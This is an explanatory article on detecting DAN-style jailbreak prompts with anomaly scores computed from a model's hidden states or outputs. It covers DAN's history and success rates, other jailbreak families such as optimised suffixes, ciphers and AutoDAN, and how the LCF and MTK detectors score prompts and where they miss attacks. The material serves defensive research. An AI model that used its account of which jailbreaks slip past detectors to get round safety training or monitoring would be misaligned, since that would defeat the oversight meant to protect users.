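# Detecting DAN-style jailbreak prompts with behavioural anomaly scores, and why detection rates vary across jailbreak families

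## What is a DAN-style jailbreak, and what is an anomaly score?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train these models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This safety training is imperfect, and since late 2022 users and researchers have found many kinds of prompt that get round it. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is among the oldest and best known. The user asks the model to play a character who has no rules, then puts the forbidden request to that character.

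Developers can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or by running a detector alongside it. Some detectors compute a behavioural anomaly score, which measures how much the model's processing of a prompt differs from its processing of ordinary prompts, and flag the prompt when the score is too high. "Behavioural" here refers to the activity inside the model, not the wording of the prompt or answer.

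### DAN prompts and their history

In a DAN prompt, the user invents a character, tells the model to become it, and claims, usually several times, that the developer's rules do not bind this character. The actual request comes last. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, call the reusable part the exploit and the attached request the payload. The exploit stays the same whatever the payload, so thousands of people can paste one that a single person wrote. Close relatives of DAN listed in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) include AIM, whose character is an amoral Machiavellian; Evil Confidant; and Developer Mode, where the user demands a normal answer and an uncensored one side by side.

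ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and people were soon trading jailbreaks for it. The main record of that first year is *Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023). They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. That 9% share comes from places where people swap prompts, so it is weak evidence of how common jailbreaks are in ordinary chatbot traffic. Researchers call jailbreaks that users share in this way in-the-wild jailbreak prompts, or IJP.

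To count the distinct ideas behind the 1,405 texts, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs whose similarity passed a cut-off of 0.5, then used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 "communities", or clusters of similar texts. Only 11 of them held nine or more prompts. The earliest and most widespread contains the original DAN prompt and its near copies. Its first prompt appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and new copies stopped appearing after October of that year, possibly because developers kept patching their models against it. The word "dan" is also among the top keywords of three other large clusters, so the DAN family extends beyond the cluster that holds the original.

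Jailbreaks in this collection averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of regular prompts. Most of them were close in meaning to harmless prompts in which users ask ChatGPT to play a part in a game or story, so role-play alone is a poor sign of an attack.

Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters and combined them with 390 forbidden questions. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT in 2023, the prompts succeeded 69% of the time on average. Five of them succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT was much harder to jailbreak, with about 71% of the prompts succeeding less than 10% of the time.

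### Whether DAN prompts still work

DAN-style jailbreaks mostly fail on recent commercial models, while some older and openly released models remain easy targets. The most useful current comparison is in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which tested 100 harmful requests with five tries each, both with DAN and as plain requests. A request counted as answered if any of the five tries succeeded.

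| Model | Answered with DAN | Answered when asked plainly |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95% | 58% |
| Llama 2 | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3 | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 5% |

On the last three models, the DAN wrapper made an answer less likely than asking directly. Luo and Han think it probably failed on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 because modern safety training targets fixed personas. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since the prompts have been public for years and any developer can train on them. However, a model's age does not fully explain its resistance, because the wrapper worked far more often on Llama 3 than on the older Llama 2.

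In *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*, Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) used DAN as a baseline on 12 harmful tasks and seven slightly newer models. It succeeded in 9.5% of cases overall. It never worked on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano, but it succeeded in 25% of cases on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher success rate for DAN, 31.8%. In the study, 48 master's students attacked a single model, Minerva-7B, mostly in Italian and over several turns. DAN succeeded in 7 of the 22 dialogues where students used it, which made it the most effective combined technique once the team set aside one task with an unusually high success rate. With 22 dialogues, a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 16% to 53%. Attacks also counted as successful if they got the model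 to reveal a secret word or part of its hidden instructions, which differs from eliciting dangerous content. The result shows that DAN could still work on a small model in 2025, but it isn't an estimate of DAN's success rate on chatbots in general.

All of these rates depend on how each study judges whether an answer counts as a success, which is a weak point of the whole literature. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight existing judging methods on 330 answers that people had labelled, leaving out obvious refusals to keep only hard cases. The judging prompt from the Shen study, run on GPT-4o mini, recognised none of the real jailbreaks. Another method found 99% of them, but about three quarters of the answers it counted as successes were not real jailbreaks. For two versions of the HarmBench judge, which Luo and Han also relied on, nearly half of the counted successes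 were wrong. So the 57% for Llama 3 may be too high. The near-zero figures look safer, because the HarmBench judges overcounted far more than they missed. *JailMeter* also re-ran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models.

Expert attackers seem to rely on other techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen hide the text in a cipher, and the other nine use methods such as role-play, injected instructions or added suffixes.

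A detector for DAN prompts is therefore most useful on models with weaker safety training, including openly released ones that organisations run themselves. Those organisations also have access to the model's internals, which an anomaly score requires. A detection rate measures something different from a success rate, because a detector can flag a DAN prompt that the model would have refused anyway, and most evaluations count that as a correct detection.

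### The other jailbreak families

A jailbreak family is a group of jailbreaks that share a technique. Hand-written prompts such as DAN came first and automated methods followed, as Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LJ-Bench*, recount. Six families besides role-play matter for what detectors catch:

- Optimised suffixes: a computer search finds a string, often gibberish to a reader, that makes a compliant answer more likely when it follows the request. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) guides the search with the gradients of an open model, and SAA (simple adaptive attacks) joins a fixed template to a suffix from random search.
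- Machine-evolved templates: AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and breeds fluent variants of them with a genetic algorithm.
- Translation: the attacker puts the request into a language that safety training covered thinly.
- Request decomposition: the attacker splits the request into pieces that look harmless one by one and has the model put them together.
- Persuasion: the attacker argues for the request, with appeals to authority, evidence or emotion.
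- Refinement by an attacking model: a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) follows one line of rewrites, while TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) follows several and drops the weak ones.

Two jailbreak methods share the name AutoDAN. One evolves prompt templates, but *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes AutoDAN as a gradient-based attack, which fits the other method. Both differ from DAN itself, although the evolved templates often inherit DAN's style.

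### Two ways in which safety training fails

To explain why such different tricks work, Giarrusso and colleagues draw on Wei and colleagues (2023), who distinguish two failures of safety training.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful, follow instructions and continue a text coherently, and also to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, for example by telling the model to stay in character or to begin its answer in a prescribed way. The model then answers a request it has learnt to refuse, because the other aims outweigh the refusal.

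The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns far more abilities from its original training text than safety training covers. It may read a rare language or decode a cipher quite well but have seen hardly any refusals written that way. The model never learnt to extend refusal to this kind of input, so a jailbreak doesn't need to outweigh it.

DAN belongs mainly under competing objectives. Giarrusso and colleagues describe it as fictional framing combined with elements of goal conflict. Persuasion plausibly belongs there too, while translation is a clear case of mismatched generalisation. Optimised suffixes are harder to classify. The search typically optimises for an agreeable opening to the answer, which sets up a conflict of objectives, but the strings it finds don't resemble anything in the safety data.

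Attacks of the second type are not necessarily the ones that look anomalous. An anomaly score compares a prompt with the harmless prompts that the score's designer collected, which differ from the model's safety training data. Those harmless prompts may include many in a language that safety training covered poorly, while a DAN prompt in everyday English may still put the model into an unusual state.

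### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a text filter, which examines only the words of a prompt. It may search for known phrases or compute perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Luo and Han list perplexity among the signals that defenders use to screen inputs. Perplexity is well suited to detecting gibberish suffixes, but a DAN prompt is mostly fluent prose, so perplexity does little to distinguish it from ordinary text.

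A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or harmless. It can be very accurate on attacks like those in its training data, but attacks change. Piet and colleagues measured the effect with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, it missed only 0.3% and flagged 0.1% of harmless queries.

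Detectors therefore do age, but for hand-written jailbreaks this happened slowly enough to manage. The result is limited because Piet and colleagues left machine-optimised attacks out of this dataset and assumed that attackers do not adapt to the detector. Even so, it sets a high standard for any other method of detecting DAN-style prompts.

An anomaly score measures how far a model's processing of a prompt is from normal. To establish what is normal, the designer runs a set of harmless prompts, called the calibration set, through the model and records how it processes them. This requires no labelled attacks, so in principle the detector can flag an attack that nobody has seen before. However, the score measures how unusual the processing is, not whether the prompt is malicious, so a harmless prompt on an odd subject may score high, and an attack that leaves the model in an ordinary state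 will go undetected.

### How the score and its error rates work

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the text as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the hidden state. If we treat hidden states as points in space, we can measure the distance between them, which tends to be small for prompts that the model processes in similar ways.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the harmless prompts in the calibration set averaged (2, 1). A new prompt with the hidden state (5, 5) differs from that average by 3 in the first number and 4 in the second. The straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which can serve as the prompt's anomaly score. Detectors such as Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) use information from many layers instead of one distance at one layer.

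Now suppose that five other harmless prompts and four DAN prompts, one of them the prompt just described, receive these scores:

- harmless: 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 6
- DAN: 2.8, 4, 5 and 7

The threshold is the score above which the detector flags a prompt. At a threshold of 4.5, the detector flags two of the four DAN prompts, so the detection rate (also called the true-positive rate) is 50%. It also flags one of the five harmless prompts, the one that scored 6, so the false-positive rate is 20%. Some researchers instead report the miss rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate. For example, Piet and colleagues report a miss rate of 13.1% for PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier from Meta, at a false-positive rate of 1%, which means its detection rate is 86.9%.

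Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more attacks. At 2.7 the detector catches all four DAN prompts but flags two harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 40%. At 6.5 it flags no harmless prompts but catches only one of the four attacks, a detection rate of 25%. A detection rate is therefore almost meaningless without its false-positive rate, since any detector can reach 100% by flagging everything. Designers often use the calibration set to choose the threshold, for instance the score that 95% of the harmless prompts stay below. This gives a false-positive rate near 5% as long as later harmless prompts resemble the calibration set.

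Researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random attack prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The four DAN prompts and five harmless prompts in the example form 20 pairs. The DAN prompt that scored 2.8 scores higher than three harmless prompts, the ones that scored 4 and 5 are each higher than four, and the one that scored 7 is higher than all five. The DAN prompt therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUROC of 1.

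Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform differently at the low false-alarm rates that matter most in use. Suppose a second detector gives the harmless prompts the same scores as the first did, but gives the four DAN prompts 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5. Each DAN prompt scores higher than four harmless prompts and lower than the one at 6, so the AUROC is again 16 out of 20, or 0.80. But if the operator can tolerate no false alarms among these prompts, the first detector catches one attack in four and the second catches none.

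## How is an anomaly score computed from a model's internal states?

LCF scores a prompt by how its hidden state changes from one layer to the next, and MTK by which stored prompts are nearest to it at each layer. Both produce a score before the model writes anything, while some other detectors need the first few words of the answer, or all of it.

### LCF: the change between layers

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents LCF, a method designed to detect three kinds of attack with a single score: jailbreaks, backdoors (secret triggers trained into a model) and prompt injections (instructions planted in an email or document that the model has to process). LCF is based on the idea that the hidden state of a harmless prompt changes smoothly from layer to layer, while an attack causes unusual jumps.

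A model reads the whole prompt in one pass, the prefill, and then generates its answer token by token. LCF takes the hidden states from the prefill at the last token of the prompt. Each token's hidden state can draw on all the tokens before it, so the last one can reflect the entire prompt. For each layer k, LCF computes the difference between that layer's hidden state and the next one's:

δₖ = hₖ₊₁ − hₖ

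Llama-3-8B yields 32 of these differences, each a list of 4,096 numbers. Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on this model, and the differences best separated attacked inputs from clean ones. The comparison used backdoored models, so it only indirectly supports using the differences to detect jailbreaks.

LCF then measures how far each difference lies from normal. From 200 harmless calibration prompts it has the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of every one of the 4,096 numbers, separately for each layer. The distance for layer k is:

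sₖ = ‖(δₖ − μₖ) / σₖ‖

The subtraction and division are done separately for each number, and the bars stand for straight-line length. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to numbers that vary little among harmless prompts, and Min and colleagues find that attacks show up most clearly in those numbers.

This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the data normally vary. The full version also accounts for correlations among the 4,096 numbers, but it requires estimating about 8.4 million quantities per layer, far too many for 200 prompts.

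These distances run higher or vary more at some layers than at others, so LCF puts them on a common scale:

zₖ = (sₖ − mₖ) / tₖ

Here mₖ and tₖ are the mean and standard deviation of layer k's distances across the calibration set. A value of 2 means the distance is two standard deviations above that layer's mean.

### Combining the layers

LCF now has one standardised score per layer and combines them into the anomaly score D:

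D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

Here z is the list of layer scores, and z̄ is its average over the calibration set, which is zero because the scores are standardised. P is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how much each layer's score varies and how closely each pair of layers moves together. If the layers were unrelated and equally variable, D would be a straight-line distance. But if two layers usually score high together, two high scores partly repeat the same evidence, so P reduces their combined weight. P gives more weight to one high score and one low score, because that combination breaks the usual pattern.

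This matrix is hard to estimate. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers and therefore 1,128 pairs of layers, and LCF estimates all their correlations from only 200 prompts. Some estimates will be too strong by chance, and inverting the matrix magnifies the error. Suppose two layers have a true correlation of 0.6, and a harmless prompt has ordinary scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The correct distance is 1.58. If the estimated correlation were 0.95, the distance would be 3.32, and the prompt might well be flagged.

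LCF reduces this risk with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, a statistical method from 2004 that mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one, in which every layer has the same variance and no two layers are correlated. A formula sets the proportions from the data, giving the simpler matrix more weight when the estimates are noisier. The resulting matrix is slightly biased towards treating layers as unrelated, but it is far more stable to invert.

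Using all the layers is safer when an operator doesn't know in advance which layers will show signs of an attack. Min and colleagues compared LCF with a version that uses only the third layer from the end, again on backdoors. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer version missed 14.2% of attacks on average, while LCF missed 0.9%. On Gemma-2, the single-layer version did slightly better, missing 0.1% compared with 0.7% for LCF, because the signal was concentrated near that layer.

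### Setting the threshold and deciding before any output

LCF sets its threshold from the same 200 harmless prompts. Scoring a prompt with statistics it helped to produce would make it look more normal than it is, so LCF leaves out one prompt at a time, estimates the covariance matrix from the other 199, and scores the one left out. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, for a target false-positive rate of 10%. It cannot go below 1.0, though the example thresholds Min and colleagues give are all well above that.

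Min and colleagues describe recomputing only the covariance estimate for each left-out prompt. If the means and standard deviations from the earlier steps still include that prompt, its score will be a little too low, and so will the threshold. This may partly explain why LCF flagged 13% to 22% of harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests, although they attribute the excess to the small calibration set.

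LCF can compute its score once the prefill ends, so it can block a prompt before the user sees any of the answer. If the score is above the threshold, the system returns a fixed safe message. Otherwise, LCF leaves the model's answer unchanged. Scoring takes very little computation compared with the prefill, which the model has to run anyway. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, throughput with LCF stayed within 0.1% of throughput without it.

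The early decision also limits what the score can detect. Min and colleagues tested whether LCF could predict which of 817 questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions a model would get wrong. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models, which is close to chance. They attribute this to the errors arising while the model generates its answer, leaving no unusual mark on the prefill. A jailbreak has to change the prompt, so LCF has something to measure in the prefill.

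### A worked example

For example, suppose a model has two layers and each hidden state consists of two numbers. At the last token of a prompt, the hidden state is (1, 1) before the first layer, (9, 2.8) after it and (12, 4.8) after the second. Subtracting each state from the next gives the two differences in the first row below. The means and standard deviations come from a calibration set, which is also invented.

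| Step | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference δ | (8, 1.8) | (3, 2) |
| Calibration mean μ | (2, 1) | (1, 0.8) |
| Calibration standard deviation σ | (5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| (δ − μ) / σ | (1.2, 1.6) | (1, 2.4) |
| Distance s | 2 | 2.6 |
| Usual distance m and its spread t | 1.4 and 0.2 | 1.24 and 0.68 |
| Standardised score z | 3 | 2 |

In the first layer, the first number is 6 away from its mean and the second is only 0.8 away, but the second number contributes more to the distance because it normally varies so little. The second layer has a larger distance than the first (2.6 against 2), but its standardised score is lower because distances vary more in that layer.

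Suppose the two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.75 in the calibration set, and that shrinkage gives the simple matrix a weight of 20%. The correlation becomes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. (With two layers and 200 prompts the real adjustment would be much smaller.) For two layers with correlation r, the formula for D works out as:

D = √((z₁² + z₂² − 2r·z₁·z₂) / (1 − r²))

With scores of 3 and 2 this is √((9 + 4 − 7.2) / 0.64), or about 3.01. If 180 of the 200 left-out calibration scores were below 2.2, the threshold would be 2.2 and LCF would flag the prompt.

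Real scores are on a larger scale because they combine dozens of layers. In one example from Min and colleagues, a harmless question about an email scored 3.52 on Llama-3, below the threshold of 5.15, so LCF allowed it. The same question with a planted instruction in the email scored 19.02.

### Why a high score doesn't mean harmful

The formula for D has no notion of a good or bad direction. Here are four prompts with different layer scores in the invented model, all with the same threshold of 2.2:

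| Layer scores | D | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.12 | allow |
| 3 and 1 | 3.16 | flag |
| −3 and −1 | 3.16 | flag |
| 2 and −1 | 3.40 | flag |

The second and third prompts have the same layer scores with opposite signs, so they get the same overall score. A negative layer score means that the difference at that layer was closer to the calibration mean than is usual for harmless prompts. LCF can therefore flag a prompt for being too close to average. The last prompt has the highest D, although neither of its layer scores is very large, because the scores at these two layers normally rise and fall together and here they diverge.

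The distance sₖ from the earlier step is also the same whether a number in the hidden state is unusually high or unusually low, and nothing in the calibration set links either to harmful content.

In another example from Min and colleagues, inserting malicious code into a programming question lowered its score on Llama-3 from 4.24 to 3.65. The threshold was 5.57, so LCF did not flag the attack. DAN prompts differ greatly from the calibration set, and LCF flagged 92% to 100% of them.

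### MTK: the nearest known prompts at each layer

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, reasoned that a jailbreak should look like a harmful request at some layers, because it usually contains one, and more like a harmless prompt at others, because the model answers it. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) tries to detect this mixture by comparing each new prompt with a reference bank.

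The bank holds 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful requests, but no jailbreaks. The harmless prompts include 200 that only sound dangerous, so that an innocent question containing an alarming word doesn't count as abnormal. Some of the harmful requests come from AdvBench, a public collection that Zhang and colleagues also used to generate their test jailbreaks, so the bank and the tests are not fully independent.

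MTK stores the hidden state of every reference prompt at its last token, for every layer. When a new prompt arrives, it does the following at each layer:

1. It measures the straight-line distance from the new prompt's hidden state to those of all 1,600 references.
2. It sorts the references from nearest to farthest.
3. It finds the ten nearest harmless references and averages their positions in the sorted list.

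If the ten nearest references are all harmless, they take positions 1 to 10 and their average position is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If 20 harmful requests are nearer than any harmless prompt, the ten nearest harmless prompts start at position 21 or later, so their average position is at least 25.5. In an invented example with four layers, a harmless prompt might produce the averages 5.5, 6, 5.5, 5.5 and a jailbreak 12, 25.5, 14, 5.5. Zhang and colleagues call this sequence of averages the prompt's trajectory.

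Ranks don't preserve the actual distances between hidden states. These distances can be much larger at one layer than at another, but a rank means the same thing at every layer, so MTK doesn't need LCF's standardisation.

The last step turns the sequence into a score with an Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers. The forest consists of many random decision trees, and MTK uses 500. Each tree repeatedly picks a layer at random and splits the sequences by whether their value at that layer is above or below a random threshold. An unusual sequence tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, so sequences that need fewer splits on average get higher anomaly scores.

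MTK fits the forest only to sequences from harmless prompts, whose scores also set the threshold, so the forest has no information about what a jailbreak's trajectory should look like. It also ignores the order of the layers. Each split concerns a single layer, so shuffling the layers in the same way for every prompt would make no systematic difference. MTK therefore detects an unusual set of ranks, which is a looser test than checking for the movement from harmful to harmless that motivated it.

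The choice of outlier method affects the results considerably. Zhang and colleagues replaced the Isolation Forest with two common alternatives and tested all three methods on Llama 2 against three kinds of jailbreak. The average AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.878 with one alternative and 0.814 with the other. A drop of 0.12 is large for a detector, though they describe performance as consistently strong across all three methods.

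MTK's score is more closely tied to harmful content than LCF's. Harmless prompts mostly have ranks near the minimum, so a sequence usually stands out by having higher ranks, and a rank rises only when harmful references are closer than harmless ones. Unfamiliar text could still look abnormal. If a prompt were equally unlike everything in the bank, harmful and harmless references would alternate in the sorted list, and the average rank would be about 10 or 11, compared with 5.5 for a typical harmless prompt.

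### Scores taken from the output

*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) presents SENTRY, which measures how unsure a model is about its own answer. Rubenbauer and colleagues expect low uncertainty when a model answers a harmless question or refuses an openly harmful one, since safety training has prepared it for both, and higher uncertainty when it answers a jailbreak. SENTRY has the model generate ten tokens and takes the negative logarithm of each token's probability, which is large for improbable tokens. It weights each value by how much removing the token changes the sentence's meaning, as measured by a separate language model, and sums the results. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would give a score of about 1.18, most of it from the last token. SENTRY flags a prompt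 if the score exceeds a threshold. An unusually confident answer never triggers a flag because the score rises only with uncertainty, whereas LCF's score rises for departures in either direction. Rubenbauer and colleagues report a clear separation between jailbreaks and other prompts, but they expect no such effect in models without safety training, and they acknowledge limits with particular models and with attackers who adapt.

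*NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answer with a collection of about 50 typical refusals, which represent what a safe model should have said. The detector takes the sentence in the answer that most resembles a refusal or apology, or the first sentence if there is none, and compares it with the collection in two ways. One is a general measure of similarity in meaning. The other is NegBLEURT, a scoring model sensitive to negation, which matters because "I can help with that" and "I cannot help with that" are otherwise very similar. An Isolation Forest then checks whether the answer is an outlier among the refusals. The method has no explicit threshold, but the forest is set to find exactly one outlier, which acts much like a threshold. The method also assumes that the prompt was harmful. Helpful answers to harmless questions don't resemble refusals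 either, so NegBLEURT Forest can judge whether an attack succeeded but can't screen ordinary traffic by itself.

### What each detector needs

The two internal scores differ less in computation than in storage. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, MTK stores about 210 million numbers for its reference bank and computes 51,200 distances per prompt. LCF stores little beyond about 260,000 means and standard deviations. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that MTK was among the faster of the detectors they timed, and that it still performs well with only the deeper half of the layers, which roughly halves the work.

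Detectors that learn from labelled attacks can be much slower. Min and colleagues compared LCF with LLMScan, an earlier detector that skips each layer in turn and replaces up to 64 tokens one by one, recording how the model's activity changes. This takes 65 to 113 passes through the model per prompt. With Qwen2.5-14B, each prompt took 4.7 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. LLMScan also needs a separate classifier for each combination of model and attack type. Its AUROC matched or exceeded LCF's in every jailbreak test, but it had trained on examples of the same attacks.

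| Detector | Access to the model | Example data | Extra work per prompt | Earliest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCF | hidden states at all layers | 200 harmless prompts | under 0.1% of throughput | before any output |
| MTK | hidden states at all layers | 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful requests | 1,600 distances per layer | before any output |
| LLMScan | internal activity, and the ability to skip layers | harmless prompts and labelled attacks of each type | 65 to 113 passes through the model | before any output |
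| SENTRY | probabilities of output tokens | scored prompts to set a threshold | ten tokens and a similarity model | after ten tokens |
| NegBLEURT Forest | text of the answer | about 50 refusals | several helper models | after the answer |

A company that rents a closed model can't use the first three methods, because the provider doesn't reveal hidden states. It may still be able to use SENTRY, since some commercial services return token probabilities, and Rubenbauer and colleagues give OpenAI's as an example. NegBLEURT Forest needs only the text. An organisation that runs an open model can use any of the five, and LCF is the easiest to add if the organisation can collect 200 harmless prompts that resemble its own traffic. MTK takes slightly more work because, unlike LCF, it requires someone to decide which requests count as harmful, though it needs no jailbreaks.

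## How many role-play jailbreaks do anomaly scores catch?

LCF flagged 92% of DAN prompts on one open model and all of them on three others. MTK flagged 73% to 96% of a broader set of jailbreaks users had shared online, with far fewer false positives. The two tests used different prompts and mostly different models, so they don't show which detector is better.

### LCF on DAN and softer role-play

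Min and colleagues ran LCF on four unmodified open models, using 50 template-based DAN prompts and 50 softer role-play prompts, which present the harmful request as a creative exercise. They calibrated LCF on its usual 200 harmless prompts, with no examples of jailbreaks.

| Model | DAN flagged | DAN AUROC | Softer role-play flagged | Softer role-play AUROC | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
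| Llama-3-8B | 92% (81–97%) | 0.927 | 62% (48–74%) | 0.896 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% (93–100%) | 0.955 | 100% (93–100%) | 0.968 | 16.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% (93–100%) | 1.00 | 94% (84–98%) | 0.923 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% (93–100%) | 0.988 | 100% (93–100%) | 0.979 | 22% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, computed from the counts with Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. On Llama-3, LCF flagged 46 of the 50 DAN prompts, which is compatible with a true rate between about 81% and 97%. Even 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 93%. The intervals overlap, so this test is only weak evidence that LCF catches DAN less reliably on Llama-3 than on the other models.

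The intervals also assume that the 50 prompts are independent. Prompts that share a template are mostly the same text with a different request at the end, so LCF may well give them similar scores. If the 50 prompts came from a handful of templates, the uncertainty about DAN prompts in general would be considerably larger than the table shows.

LCF's false-positive rate exceeded its 10% target on every model. On Gemma-2, LCF had an AUROC of 1.00 for DAN, so with a better threshold it could have caught every DAN prompt with almost no false positives.

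LCF also flagged every DAN prompt on Qwen2.5-7B, but it would catch at most about 77% of them if an operator raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, down from 16.5%. The AUROC of 0.955 means that the harmless prompt scored higher in 4.5% of all pairs of one DAN prompt and one harmless prompt. The top-scoring 1% of harmless prompts can account for at most 1 of those 4.5 percentage points. The other 3.5 must come from the 15.5% of harmless prompts that lie between the two thresholds, because those below the old threshold scored lower than every DAN prompt. Harmless prompts between the thresholds can outscore only DAN prompts that are also below the new threshold, so at least 3.5/15.5 of the DAN prompts, or about 23%, must be below it. This limit assumes that Min and colleagues computed the AUROC and the 16.5% from the same harmless prompts.

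### Why DAN is an easy target

Min and colleagues attribute the high rates to DAN's explicit instructions to ignore all rules, which produce hidden states very unlike those of the calibration prompts. Zhang and colleagues, who designed MTK, note that even a plain distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) can detect hand-written jailbreaks such as DAN with almost perfect accuracy, so a high detection rate on DAN is weak evidence that LCF's more elaborate calculation helps.

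LLMScan, which trains on labelled attacks, reached an AUROC of 1.000 for both DAN and softer role-play on all four models. However, it trained on 70% of the prompts and was tested on the other 30%, so each score comes from about 15 attack prompts that probably resemble its training prompts.

The softer prompts were harder to detect on Llama-3, where LCF missed 19 of 50. This gap is too large to put down to chance. Min and colleagues suggest that Llama-3's hidden states are less sensitive to changes in the style of a request, but they did not test this. The threshold also appears to matter, since Llama-3's AUROC of 0.896 is only slightly below Gemma-2's 0.923, yet LCF flagged 94% of the softer prompts on Gemma-2.

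The typical missed prompt was mildly unusual for Llama-3, but not unusual enough to reach the threshold. The AUROC of 0.896 means that a harmless prompt scored higher than a softer role-play prompt in 10.4% of pairs. Even if all of those pairs involved the 38% of softer role-play prompts that were missed, a harmless prompt would score higher than a missed one only 27% of the time on average (10.4/38).

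Detector performance also varies a lot between individual role-play templates. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) lists results for separate hand-written jailbreaks on Guanaco-13B, an older open model. The paper's own detector, FJD, had an AUROC of 0.906 on AIM and about 0.90 on two versions of Developer Mode, but only 0.699 on Evil Confidant. GradSafe, which looks for characteristic patterns in the model's gradients, fell from 0.924 on AIM to 0.539 on Evil Confidant, barely better than chance. Perplexity was near or below chance on all four, with AUROCs from 0.387 to 0.549. These detectors differ from LCF, but their results make it risky to assume that 50 DAN prompts represent role-play jailbreaks in general.

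### MTK on in-the-wild jailbreaks and AutoDAN

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) report the most careful independent test of MTK in *Beyond AUROC*. They ran MTK's released code on four open models and set its threshold on about 1,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot users, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. They then measured the actual rate on 500 other prompts from the same source.

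Two of the twelve attack sets are close to DAN. One has 80 in-the-wild prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues. DAN is the most widespread type in that collection, but the results combine all 80 prompts. The other set has 500 machine-evolved AutoDAN prompts.

| Model | In-the-wild flagged | In-the-wild AUROC | AutoDAN flagged | AutoDAN AUROC | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
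| Llama 2 | 96.3% (90–99%) | 0.981 | 93.6% (91–95%) | 0.969 | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 | 93.8% (86–97%) | 0.982 | 95.6% (93–97%) | 0.984 | 3.2% |
| Mistral | 93.8% (86–97%) | 0.985 | 10.8% (8–14%) | 0.925 | 4.8% |
| Vicuna | 72.5% (62–81%) | 0.936 | 74.4% (70–78%) | 0.961 | 4.2% |

On the in-the-wild prompts, MTK did about equally well on the first three models and clearly worse on Vicuna. These are good results for a detector trained without any jailbreaks, and its low false-positive rates make them look more impressive than LCF's at first.

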